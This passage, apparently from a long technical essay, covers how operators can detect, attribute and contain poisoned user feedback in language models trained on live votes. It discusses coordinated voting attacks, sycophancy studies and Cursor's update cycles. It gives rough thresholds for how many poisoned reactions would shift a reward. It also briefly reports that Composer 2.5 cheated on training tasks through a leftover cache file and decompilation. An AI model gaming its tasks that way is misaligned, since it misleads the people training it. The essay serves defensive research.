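Chance links are common in large clusters. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 365 chance of sharing a registration date and a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a network. If these are independent, one pair in 365,000 would share both. A cluster of 1,000 accounts contains 499,500 pairs, so the investigator should expect one or two such matches by chance. Often the links aren't independent. Students who join a service in their first week at university may share a date and a network without knowing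 one another.

A group of accounts in which most members have several unusual links to others is better evidence of coordination than a chain in which each account has one link to the next, because a chain can join thousands of strangers through a few public networks. The investigator should record the type of each link in case someone later has to explain why an account was in the group.

### Measuring a group's effect

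Once the operator suspects a group, retraining without its data gives a more reliable estimate of its effect than adding up attribution scores. To save computation, the operator can train a small model, or only LoRA weights, from the checkpoint before the suspect update. Several runs with and without the group show how much the result varies by chance. The operator should repeat the test on the full model before relying on the size of the effect, because a small model may learn the poison more easily or less easily than the full model does.

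The operator also needs to compare the result with removing random groups of the same size. In the sixty-vote example, a random group of 40 votes would on average contain eight for the truth and 32 for the false answer, so removing it would leave the true answer at 0.20. The chance that a random removal would restore it to 0.60 is less than one in ten million. But any 40 of the 48 votes for the false answer would pass this test, even a group that includes all eight cast by honest users. A stricter comparison uses random groups of votes that cover the same topic and support the same answer. If removing these groups has the same effect as removing the suspected group, the operator can identify the coordinated accounts only by the links between them.

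When there are many suspected groups, the operator can remove several at once, which is called group testing. If one of 64 groups causes the behaviour, removing 32 shows which half contains it, and repeatedly halving the remaining suspects finds the group in six rounds in total. The method can fail when the poison is redundant. If either of two groups is enough to cause the behaviour and they fall into different halves, removing either half leaves the behaviour almost unchanged.

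The sixty votes show the same problem in a milder form. If the operator divides the coordinated votes into two groups of 20, removing either group alone changes the log-odds by log(48/28), or 0.54. The two results add up to 1.08, well below the full effect of 1.79. If the operator instead starts with only the 20 honest votes and adds one group, the log-odds change by log(28/8), or 1.25. The average of 0.54 and 1.25 is half the full effect, which is a fair share for each group. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Computing it requires training on every combination of the groups, so it is practical only for a short list of groups.

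A correct identification can look wrong if the investigator has found only part of the group. Removing 20 of the 40 coordinated accounts, for example, would raise the probability of the true answer only from 0.20 to 0.30, which is 30% of the log-odds effect of removing all 40. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) describes the same problem with backdoors. If an operator removes only the poison it has found and retrains, the remaining poison can bring the backdoor back. A small improvement after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the suspected accounts were harmless.

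### False discoveries

Searching many clusters produces false alarms, just as tracking many topics does. If a search produces 5,000 harmless clusters of 20 accounts each, a test that wrongly flags 1% of them would flag 50 clusters, containing 1,000 accounts in total.

Searching also exaggerates the effect of the groups it finds. If random variation between training runs typically changes a measured effect by one percentage point, the largest result among 1,000 harmless groups will be about 3.2 points. An investigator who reported only that group would appear to have found a substantial cause.

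A stricter threshold solves this in principle but may require far too many training runs. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 5,000 clusters below 5%, the usual correction divides 5% by 5,000, so each cluster would have to pass at the 0.001% level. Testing a cluster at that level would mean comparing it with about 100,000 random groups and retraining the model for each one.

The investigator can do most of the screening with existing scores, without retraining the model. One way is to shuffle the account labels among interactions on the same question and day, so that each account keeps the same number of interactions but receives other people's votes. The investigator then adds up the scores for each group of linked accounts again and records the highest total. Repeating this a thousand times shows how high the best group would score if the links had nothing to do with the votes.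 A real group is worth testing if its total beats the recorded total in at least 95% of the shuffles. Comparing it with the highest total from each shuffle corrects for the number of groups searched.

In the sixty-vote example, the forty linked accounts have a total of 0.83. Shuffling would give the group, on average, 32 votes for the false answer, eight for the truth, and a total of zero.

If ten groups pass, the investigator can retrain the model without each one in turn and compare the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size and kind. Because there are ten tests, the 5% significance threshold drops to 0.5% for each group. A group meets that threshold if removing it has a larger effect than removing any of 199 random groups. At ten minutes each, the 199 random runs would take about 33 hours on one machine, but suspected groups of similar size and kind could share them.

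These calculations are valid only if the investigator chose the target, the clustering rules and the kinds of account links before looking at the results. Trying five cluster sizes and three targets, then reporting the combination that makes one group look worst, amounts to running up to fifteen searches. If the investigator needs to adjust the rules, they can adjust them on one update's feedback and apply the final version to another's. They should also use new training runs to measure the effect of any group that passes, because the runs used to select it probably exaggerate its effect.

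## Telling malicious users from honest ones with large influence

Suppose a group of accounts passes these tests, and retraining without its votes stops the model from recommending the supplement. The operator then knows that the votes caused the behaviour, but can't tell from influence scores whether the voters meant to cause it.

The formulas use the text of an interaction, the vote and the model's weights, but nothing about the person. If an honest user who misread an article and a paid account upvote the same false answer in the same training step, the two votes get identical scores. TracIn may score them differently if training used them at different times, but only because of the order of the data. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, changed 20% of the labels for one class in a medical imaging dataset and found that the mislabelled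 images consistently had higher influence scores. Those scores would have been the same whether the errors were accidental or deliberate.

### Honest users with high scores

An expert on a rare topic may have a large influence because few other people give feedback on it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how common such influence is in image classification. They trained 2,000 classifiers on random subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared those whose subset included a given photograph with those whose subset did not. For 1,462 test photographs, about 3% of the test set, they found a training photograph that raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of these, only one training photograph had an effect that large.

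The photographs the classifiers had to memorise were a mix of unusual but correct examples and mislabelled ones. According to the theory Feldman and Zhang were testing, the two kinds can be statistically indistinguishable. An operator who discarded every unusual, influential vote could therefore lose the vote of the only pharmacist who had corrected the model on an uncommon drug.

People who disagree with the reward model also have more influence, because a vote has a larger gradient weight when the model assigned it a low probability. This raises the scores of people with unpopular views and of the first person to correct an error, but not of someone who makes the same correction after many others have.

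The same effect could raise the scores of people who write in a minority dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models are biased against African American Language. If a reward model predicts that users will reject a response in that dialect, each honest vote for such a response gets a large gradient weight because it contradicts the prediction. Filtering by style could make this worse, because attackers can use the dialect too. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic responses. When these pairs made up 1% of the fine-tuning data, a small Llama model became markedly more toxic towards prompts in the dialect. A filter that learned to recognise this poison by its style would also remove feedback from the people the attack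 harms.

Frequent voters can have high total scores whether or not they are right. Koh and colleagues studied short rules that automatically labelled sentences about chemicals and diseases. Rules that labelled more sentences had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. An honest person can also look helpful or harmful depending on what the investigator measures. In the same study, paid workers who improved the model on some genres of text made it worse on others. These workers' influence did not depend on how much they wrote.

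Attackers can have low influence scores, as the forty coordinated accounts did in the sixty-vote example. An attacker whose votes the operator discarded before training has exactly zero influence, despite having the same intent as one who succeeded.

### Why most flagged accounts would be innocent

Malicious users are rare, so even an accurate detector would mostly flag honest people. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 200 are malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It flags

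200 × 0.95 = 190 attackers

999,800 × 0.01 = 9,998 honest users

Only 190 of the 10,188 flagged accounts are malicious, or 1.9%.

These error rates are optimistic for influence scores. At the rates from Min and colleagues' length experiment (80% caught, 34% wrongly flagged), a detector of malicious accounts would flag 160 of 200 attackers and about 340,000 of 1 million honest users.

A second signal helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that an honest user who triggers one is no more likely than other honest users to trigger the other. Suppose the second signal has the same error rates and the operator flags only accounts that trigger both. The operator then flags about 180 attackers and only about 100 honest users, so 64% of the flags are correct, but misses about ten more attackers than with the first signal alone.

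However, signals often have a common cause. The pharmacist who votes on hundreds of answers about blood-pressure tablets may have both a high influence score and gradients that closely resemble those of the suspected group. If 30% of the honest users who trigger the first signal also trigger the second, the operator would flag about 3,000 honest users, and only 6% of the flags would be correct.

| Signals an account must trigger | Attackers flagged | Honest users flagged | Correct flags |
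|---|---|---|---|
| One | 190 | 9,998 | 1.9% |
| Two, with a common cause | about 180 | about 3,000 | 6% |
| Two, independent | about 180 | about 100 | 64% |
| Three, independent | about 171 | about 1 | 99% |

An investigator can also check fewer accounts. If only 2,000 accounts voted on blood-pressure tablets, including all 200 attackers, the original detector would flag 190 attackers and 18 honest users. But this assumes that it flags honest users who voted on the tablets no more often than other honest users. It would flag them much more often if it measured influence on the model's answers about the tablets, because their votes affect those answers more than other honest users' votes do.

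### Harm without an attacker

The calculation assumes that there are attackers, but a model can learn harmful behaviour from feedback even when there are none. The clearest public case is an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's two published accounts of what went wrong don't mention an attack.

In its first account of the sycophantic update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It mentioned thumbs votes only as one of the signals it normally uses to shape the model. In a second account a few days later, it said the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs votes, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward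 signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Neither account gives results for a model trained without the new reward, so it is unclear how much of the problem the votes caused.

A user who upvoted a kind reply after a bad day did nothing wrong. OpenAI chose to use such votes as a reward and set their weight, so searching for the most influential accounts would have led investigators to the wrong people.

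Honest votes modestly favour agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade responses in three collections of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, the preferred response was more agreeable than the other in 28% of comparisons and less agreeable in 20%. The difference was often large where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly, but it was even larger, at 23 percentage points, when the user had made an invalid moral claim. In Community Alignment, which collected preferences from people in five countries, voters slightly favoured the less agreeable response to such claims. The influence of honest voters therefore depends on who they are and what the operator asks them to judge.

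*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) also gives evidence that preferences are not the main source of sycophancy. It tested three families of openly released models after each stage of training. On three measures of sycophancy, the models' scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This doesn't settle the GPT-4o case, because at least two of the three families learned from language models' preferences rather than users' votes.

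### Sycophancy that nobody could filter out

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a case in which preference training increased sycophancy, but no small set of examples was responsible. They asked OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion weights, factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged it with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

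The preference data contained about 260,000 pairs of responses. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the preferred response never gave in to a false correction. Across the whole dataset, preferred responses agreed with users no more often than rejected ones. The problem came from which models wrote the responses. For about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred response and a much smaller one wrote every rejected response. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when challenged. Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on these pairs, and it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the preferred and rejected responses, the rate fell to 0.6%.

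They then ranked the pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's activation probe, which had worked well on harmful compliance, but removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophancy. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the half that the two models had written were enough to produce the full effect, so an operator could discard more than 70% of the dataset and the model would still become as sycophantic. Blank and colleagues recommend having models with similar levels of sycophancy write the preferred and rejected responses.

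The result appears to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding for the same model. They measured how often the model gave in when a user disputed its correct answers, and found that preference training raised the rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their users objected up to four times, more forcefully each time, whereas Blank and colleagues used one short challenge. The model in Yang and colleagues' test may therefore already have given in so often before training that the rate had less room to rise.

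Blank and colleagues' experiment involved no users, and nobody has shown that a harmful tendency in real votes would be spread as thinly. If it were, each account would contribute very little to it, and the people at the top of a ranking would be more or less arbitrary. An investigator who removes the highest-ranked feedback and sees no improvement should therefore consider that there may be no culprit, or that part of a coordinated group may remain.

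### Evidence that bears on intent

The strongest evidence may be a prompt that someone wrote to get a particular answer, which they then rewarded, like the random-choice requests in Hillel and colleagues' attack. A teacher might send such a request to show a class how the model behaves, but would have no reason to upvote only the false sentence. If the model writes the false sentence half the time and a person upvotes whatever appears, four upvotes will all go to the false sentence one time in 16. Fifty independent accounts with four upvotes each would almost never all upvote only the false sentence by chance. Someone who sincerely believed the false sentence might also reward only that one, but would have little reason to ask for a random choice.

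Near-duplicate prompts are weaker evidence because honest users also copy prompts from tutorials, homework and popular posts. An investigator can search for where the prompt came from. A homework sheet suggests an innocent explanation, while a forum post that also tells readers which answer to upvote suggests a campaign.

A burst of votes within a few minutes could come from an attacker's script or from viewers of a television programme. If a programme caused it, many people outside the suspected group would probably ask about the same subject at the same time. Investigators should also read the answer that people voted on, because a sudden wave of downvotes may mean that the latest update made the model worse. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that most negative feedback in conversations results from unsatisfying answers.

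Links between accounts, such as a shared device or network, don't show what the accounts' owners were trying to do. Thirty students doing the same exercise in a computer room would send similar prompts at the same time from one network. An investigator who treated the similarity, the timing and the network as independent evidence could become almost certain that the students were attackers.

### Judging an account by its other feedback

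An investigator can also check whether an account gives sensible feedback on other topics. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta tested this idea in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) by simulating users who labelled messages as safe or unsafe. Half were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, and half were "trolls", who in the main experiment gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Each user labelled about ten messages, and the researchers trained a small safety classifier on these labels.

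One of their methods scored each label x as follows:

trust(x) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · (average f of the user's other labels)

Here f(x) is the probability that a classifier trained on other parts of the data gives to the user's label, and α is the weight on that label's own f(x). Suppose α is 0.5 and f(x) is 0.3 for one label. That label's trust score is 0.6 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.25 if they average 0.2.

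The classifier misclassified 4% of test messages with helpers alone and 31% with trolls. Removing suspicious labels one at a time reduced the error rate to 19%, and the trust score reduced it to 15%. The best method removed the worst users entirely, then removed suspicious labels from the rest, which reduced the rate to 12%. Removing exactly the trolls' wrong labels would have reduced it to 8%.

The best method also discarded a lot of good data, since only 54% of the examples it removed were ones it was meant to catch. Half the users in that test were trolls, and the share of wrongful removals would be far higher on a service where one account in 5,000 is malicious. When there were no trolls, some methods slightly raised the error rate by removing honest labels.

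No method helped against "gaslight" trolls, who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. Removing whole users removed 63% of the troll examples and no good ones, yet the error rate rose from 21% to 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the methods may have failed because nobody had supplied correctly labelled examples of such messages. Correct examples could also be missing when an attacker targets an obscure product.

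The researchers also tested the trust score on 527 messages from people who talked to BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. The score identified low-quality messages better when it also used the same person's other messages. The low-quality messages were mostly off-topic, nonsensical or rude, which makes them easier to recognise than a plausible vote for a false answer.

Judging accounts this way has two weaknesses. An attacker can build up trust by giving ordinary feedback on other topics, and an honest person who often disagrees with the majority gets a low score. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of labels for hateful posts, illustrates the second problem. Three people labelled each post, and the study could not determine whether someone who disagreed with the other two had different standards or had misread the post.

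Removing such people can change what the model learns about right and wrong. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, which reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They regard much inconsistent feedback as noise, so the new judgements may be better. But an operator that used such a filter to catch attackers would also change the model's values, perhaps without noticing.

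### Poisoning as protest

Some people who deliberately poison models consider it legitimate. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that wants to make AI systems less useful, partly to discourage companies from taking creative work without permission. Some supporters want to fill the internet with misleading text. Artists use Nightshade, a tool that makes images harder for models to learn from but barely changes how they look to people.

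These people mainly target material that companies collect from the web, but someone with the same aims could also upvote nonsense in a chat assistant. The operator would have good reason to exclude this poisoned feedback, but it need not involve fraud. A protester may use one account under their own name and announce what they are doing, while someone who buys 400 accounts to promote a supplement is deceiving both the operator and its users. An operator that treated the two alike would punish dissent as if it were fraud. But false medical answers can harm users whatever the protester's motives, and TechRadar warns that the damage could reach hospital and banking systems, which often have narrower data and fewer checks.

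Some coordinated protests are honest feedback rather than poisoning. Suppose a patients' association asks its members to vote down an answer that calls their illness imaginary. The votes would be coordinated, arriving together on similar prompts from people who know one another, but each member would be giving an honest opinion. The operator should check whether the association is right before looking for links between the accounts.

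### Matching the response to the evidence

An operator can decide what to do with a user's feedback separately from what to do with their account. Leaving a few honest votes out of one update usually does little harm, but an honest user whose account is closed can lose their conversations and work. The operator should therefore require much stronger evidence to act against an account than to exclude its feedback.

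| Evidence | Feedback | Account |
|---|---|---|
| High influence alone | Keep it, and check whether the claim is true | No action |
| A signal with common innocent explanations, such as a burst of votes | Give it less weight in the next update | No action |
| Several signals without an obvious common cause | Leave it out while a person reviews it | No action before the review ends |
| A reviewer finds deliberate poisoning without fraud | Exclude it | Stop training on its votes, tell the user and offer an appeal |
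| A reviewer finds fraud, such as purchased accounts | Exclude it | Suspend it and offer an appeal |

Human review is practical only after the operator has reduced the number of false alarms. At ten minutes each, the 10,188 accounts that triggered one signal would take one reviewer about 42 working weeks. The roughly 280 that triggered two independent signals would take just over a week.

Influence scores can help reviewers decide what to read first. Koh and Liang reversed 10% of the labels in a dataset of about 4,000 emails, then simulated a person who went through the emails in order of influence, decided whether each label was wrong, and corrected those that were. This repaired the dataset after fewer checks than going through the emails at random or starting with those the model fitted worst.

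A language model is a risky substitute for that person. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared responses that a model had revised with and without user feedback. When the model could fix a problem only with the feedback, language-model judges often preferred the version that was still wrong. A judge that shares the original model's mistake might classify a pharmacist's correction as an attack.

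Reviewers should assess the disputed claim before they see the influence score or the links between accounts, because these could prejudice them. A different reviewer should handle any appeal, and the user needs enough information to respond. A student who hears only that their activity was suspicious won't know to explain that the prompt came from a homework sheet. If the operator separates votes from user IDs to protect privacy, it may have no account to act against and may only be able to change how it treats the feedback.

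### Reducing weight without accusing anyone

An operator can limit the effect of suspicious feedback by applying one rule to everybody. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes such a rule for rating notes that coding agents share within a company. The system accepts one vote per identity on each note and calculates

adjusted approval = (upvotes + 5) / (all votes + 10)

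This version, for votes by agents, treats every note as if it had already received ten evenly split votes, so three upvotes raise its approval from 50% to 62% rather than 100%. The system doesn't train a model on these votes, but an operator could use the same formula to calculate a reward from users' reactions to a response.

The rule protects against a few early votes better than against many accounts, since forty upvotes and no downvotes would still give an answer 90% approval. The rule also weakens honest corrections. One downvote from a pharmacist would lower a dangerous answer's approval only from 50% to 45%. If disputed medical answers were sent to an expert, the expert could confirm the correction and the operator could then restore its full weight.

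An operator can apply a rule that reduces the weight of unusual feedback without proving bad intent, and nobody loses their account if the rule makes a mistake. But users may never find out that the operator is discounting their views, so they can't appeal. The operator should regularly check which topics, languages and dialects lose the most weight, using samples reviewed by hand. If honest votes in one dialect keep losing weight, the operator should change the rule even if no user has complained.

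## Responding before the next update: time limits, quarantine, rollback and retraining

One reviewer would need just over a week to check the about 280 accounts that trigger two independent signals. Some services that learn from their users release several new checkpoints a day, so in that time the model might go through dozens of updates, many of them based on feedback about responses that the poison had already changed. Computers can trace feedback much faster, but people still have to notice the fault and decide what to do. An operator that updates its model this often therefore usually has to contain the damage before it knows who caused it.

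### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor has described two short update cycles, one of them for its coding model Composer. Jackson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that each Composer cycle starts with billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current checkpoint. Cursor converts what users did in those sessions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and tests the new checkpoint. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Users typically react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, so code that a poisoner accepts early in the morning could affect other people's suggestions by the afternoon.

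In a comparison on Cursor's users, training Composer 1.5 on live use made its edits stay in the codebase 2.28% more often, reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%, and cut the delay before a response by 10.3%.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more ways to earn rewards it doesn't deserve, but they argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation because users want working code. This is a reasonable argument about a model that cheats, but it doesn't apply to a user who wants the model to fail, because that user will accept bad code without complaining.

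Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, had an even shorter cycle. According to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. Jain gives a simplified version of the reward, which is 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when Tab suggests nothing. If people accept a certain kind of suggestion with probability p, its average reward is

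0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore encourages suggestions that people accept more than a quarter of the time. If honest users accept an insecure suggestion 10% of the time and poisoners always accept it, the poisoners have to supply more than one in six reactions to push the acceptance rate above 25%. If few people see the suggestion, a handful of accounts could be enough. Tab's real reward also depends on other factors, including the size of the suggestion, so one in six is a rough guide.

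Cursor could run a five-hour cycle for Composer in the spring of 2026, but it is unclear whether it still does. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, recorded a couple of weeks after the launch of Composer 2, the model's research lead, Federico Cassano, said Cursor was releasing versions trained on live feedback every few hours and trying to shorten the interval. He expected to lengthen it again as the model took on longer tasks. Cursor has neither confirmed nor withdrawn the five-hour figure in its later announcements. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, concentrates on simulated tasks. *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July, presents a larger model trained jointly with SpaceXAI and promises to keep offering Composer 2.5. *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer reinforcement learning run weighted towards problems that take many hours.

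Other providers have described slower or less definite cycles. Willison (2025), summarising OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update, noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch about a year earlier. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for the Copilot feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. It tests them offline, has its own engineers use them, and then tries the most promising on a small percentage of real requests. If updates are weeks or months apart, a week-long investigation can finish before the next one, whereas even a one-day investigation is too slow for a five-hour cycle.

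### How long an investigation takes

The longest delay may come before anyone starts investigating. Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update on 28 April 2025, after three days, or about 14 five-hour cycles. A missing security check in one kind of program would be much harder to notice than flattery that reaches every ChatGPT user.

Once somebody suspects poisoning, a well-prepared team might finish responding in a day. The time budget below uses the number of suspect accounts and the ten-minute retraining runs from the earlier examples. The other figures are assumptions.

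| Stage | Hours | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the fault and build a target | 3 | Saved checkpoints and a trusted set are ready |
| Score the interactions from the suspect update | 5 | Scoring takes no longer than the update did |
| Cluster interactions and link accounts | 2 | The account records still exist |
| Retrain without the suspects and with random removals | 7 | 200 runs of ten minutes on five machines |
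| Review 280 accounts | 6 | Eight reviewers, ten minutes per account |
| Decide on a response | 1 | Someone with the authority is available |

Cursor could release four or five Composer checkpoints and 12 to 16 Tab checkpoints in those 24 hours. Each would learn from reactions to its contaminated predecessor, and honest users may accept insecure code because it runs. If the model writes an insecure line in 2% of its solutions and each update multiplies that rate by 1.3, the rate is 7.4% after five updates. The list of suspects also goes out of date, because it only covers feedback up to the start of the investigation and the poisoners may have kept voting since then.

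The operator can save some time by having reviewers start on the highest-scoring group while the computers test the others. The scores may also be ready before anyone asks for them. Human review is harder to speed up. Doubling the reviewers saves three hours in this budget, but a disputed claim about a medicine or a security setting may have to wait for the one person who can judge it.

### What scoring costs

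An operator scores an interaction with a gradient method by running the model forward over the text and then backward to get the gradient. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that training takes about as much computation as three forward passes, because the backward calculation is about twice the size of the forward one. Scoring an interaction once therefore takes about as much computation as training on it once. An operator that can train on a batch within its cycle should also be able to score it in the same cycle, if it is willing to roughly double the computation.

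The amount is affordable for a company of Cursor's size. Composer 2 started from an openly released model with about a trillion weights, of which about 30 billion are active for any one token. The forward and backward passes together take about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, so for two billion tokens the total is

6 × 30 billion × 2 billion = 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations

A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need 250 hours, and 100 such processors would need 2.5 hours. Cassano said that Cursor has tens of thousands of processors. These times are underestimates, because training adds the gradients of many interactions together, and keeping them separate takes more computation and memory.

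Calculating influence can take much less time than a full extra training pass. In Hu and colleagues' experiment on toxic text, it took about 2.5% as long as the optimisation in standard training, and in their games and simulated control tasks it took 4% to 12% as long. These shares are low partly because the researchers scored each record only once, whereas PPO usually trains on the same batch several times. The share would be larger for an operator that trains on each batch only once.

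These scores are for a target chosen in advance. If the target becomes known only after users complain, the operator can work much faster from compressed gradients saved during training than from the original text. For a service that made 33 updates in a week, each based on 100,000 interactions, recomputing all 3.3 million gradients would take about 15 days on one machine at the rate Min and colleagues measured for their reward model. With saved gradients, the operator only needs to compute new ones for the target. Computing 6,600 gradients, for 100 pairs of good and bad answers at 33 checkpoints, would take about 45 minutes, and comparing them with the saved ones would take roughly another 50. An activation method such as Xiao and Aranguri's also saves time, because it needs only the forward pass, which is about a third of the computation.

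An operator could create the sketches while it waits for user feedback. Cassano said that training on live feedback leaves Cursor's processors idle for long periods, because Cursor trains each checkpoint only on reactions to that checkpoint's own responses. Those processors could score the previous batch in the meantime. The operator would get the results one cycle too late to keep poison out of that batch's update, but could still withdraw the update.

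Coding agents make per-interaction estimates unreliable. Min and colleagues scored pairs of chat responses, whereas a single Composer 2.5 rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Cursor. To show the model which step went wrong, Cursor also inserts a short hint at that step and trains the model to act more like it did with the hint, even when the hint is absent. An investigator would have to save the hint and include the loss from this extra training in the gradient, or the score would cover only part of what the model learned from the session.

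Recomputed gradients can also be wrong. Composer's base model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides part of Cursor's training infrastructure, told Sequoia Capital that tiny rounding differences can change which experts the model uses when the operator runs the same text again. The gradient would then be computed for an expert that had no part in the response. Training systems can avoid this by recording which experts the model used. If the operator deletes that record after the update, investigators may get different scores than they would have at the time.

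### Screening, scoring during training and tracing

An operator can look for poisoned feedback before training on it, during training, or after someone reports harm. Earlier checks prevent more damage but rely on less evidence.

| When | What it can find | What it misses | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Copied prompts, linked accounts, responses that fail a content check | Harmless-looking feedback that changes an unrelated behaviour | Nobody, if the check succeeds |
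| During the update | Feedback that pushes the model towards a behaviour on a prepared list | Behaviours that are not on the list, and effects that develop over several updates | Nobody, if the operator waits for the scores before release |
| After harm appears | Feedback from any saved update that pushed the model towards the reported behaviour | Honest feedback that exists only because of earlier poison | Everyone who used the contaminated checkpoints |

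Screening before training suits the published voting attacks because they leave the false claim or insecure code in the logs. Automated reviewers could read long coding sessions at a scale that people couldn't. Cursor already uses AI agents to monitor training on simulated tasks. These agents helped Cursor discover that Composer 2.5 had cheated on two tasks. In one, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In the other, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out for itself. Cursor has not reported using such agents to find dishonest users.

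If the operator scores interactions during the update, it can use the right weights and optimiser records instead of reconstructing them. To keep poison out, it has to calculate the scores before it changes the weights, or be prepared to discard the result and repeat the update. It also needs a list of targets, which for a coding service might include disabled certificate checks, hard-coded passwords and recommendations of unfamiliar packages. Calculating gradients for a few hundred such targets takes little compute compared with processing a large batch of interactions, but a poisoner may choose something that isn't on the list. Saved sketches partly solve this by letting the operator score the same interactions later against a new target.

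Release tests can't be relied on to catch poisoning. Cursor's tests look for a loss of general ability, which poison on a narrow subject may not cause. A trial on live users could favour the poisoned checkpoint. GitHub tracks how often users accept or hide suggestions, and Jackson and colleagues measured how often edits stayed in the codebase. An insecure solution that runs without errors and takes less setup than a secure one could do well on both measures. The tests may also be flawed. Cursor disclosed that an earlier copy of its codebase had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data and given the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, which Cursor also uses to check Composer's updates.

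### What it costs to hold feedback back

Quarantine means storing new feedback until it has passed a check. For a model that learns from a fixed dataset, a day's quarantine does little except delay training by a day. It causes a bigger problem in online reinforcement learning. Jain explains that the training formula estimates how to change the model by averaging over the model's own responses and their rewards. Once the model has been updated, the stored responses come from a different model, and the estimate is no longer correct.

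An operator that holds feedback for 24 hours but keeps releasing checkpoints will train on feedback that is four or five checkpoints out of date. Jackson and colleagues avoid such data because it makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Slightly stale data is tolerable. In Cursor's simulated training, the processors that write code keep running while others update the model, so some responses come from weights that are a few steps old. Dzhulgakov estimated that the loss from this might be a few percent, and said that keeping all the processors busy more than made up for it. A few steps in that system take minutes, so his estimate doesn't show how much a day's delay would hurt training.

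The operator can instead keep the same checkpoint in service until the check finishes. The feedback then stays fresh, but a five-hour cycle becomes a 29-hour one, so the model is updated once in the time that would have allowed almost six updates. The loss in quality would probably be less than sixfold, since the longer wait also produces a larger batch, and Jackson and colleagues report that live rewards are so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress. They also expect agents to work for hours before hearing from a user, and a service with such long tasks has to wait for its feedback anyway.

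Quarantining only the riskiest feedback is less disruptive than quarantining all of it. An operator might train immediately on votes from long-standing accounts about common tasks, and hold votes on topics where a few new accounts supply most of the reactions. If the check takes longer than a training cycle, though, the held votes will be too old for ordinary online training and will in effect be discarded. Experts on rare subjects are the most likely to lose their votes this way. An operator could add their corrections to a fixed dataset for a later round of preference optimisation, which doesn't need responses from the current model.

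A limited release also reduces the harm. If a new checkpoint first serves 2% of requests, the operator can collect fresh feedback on it and compare it with its predecessor on the list of targets while the predecessor still serves the other 98%. This comparison catches a change that is already measurable between the two checkpoints, but it misses one that builds up over many small updates unless the operator also compares each checkpoint with one from several weeks earlier.

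### Freezing and rolling back

When a target behaviour becomes more frequent and the operator has a plausible reason to suspect poisoning, it should first stop training on new feedback, though it can keep collecting and storing it. Freezing training prevents the next checkpoint from learning from the contaminated one. It doesn't require accusing anyone, and it delays improvement by only a few hours if the alarm was false. Users still get the bad responses until the operator replaces the model.

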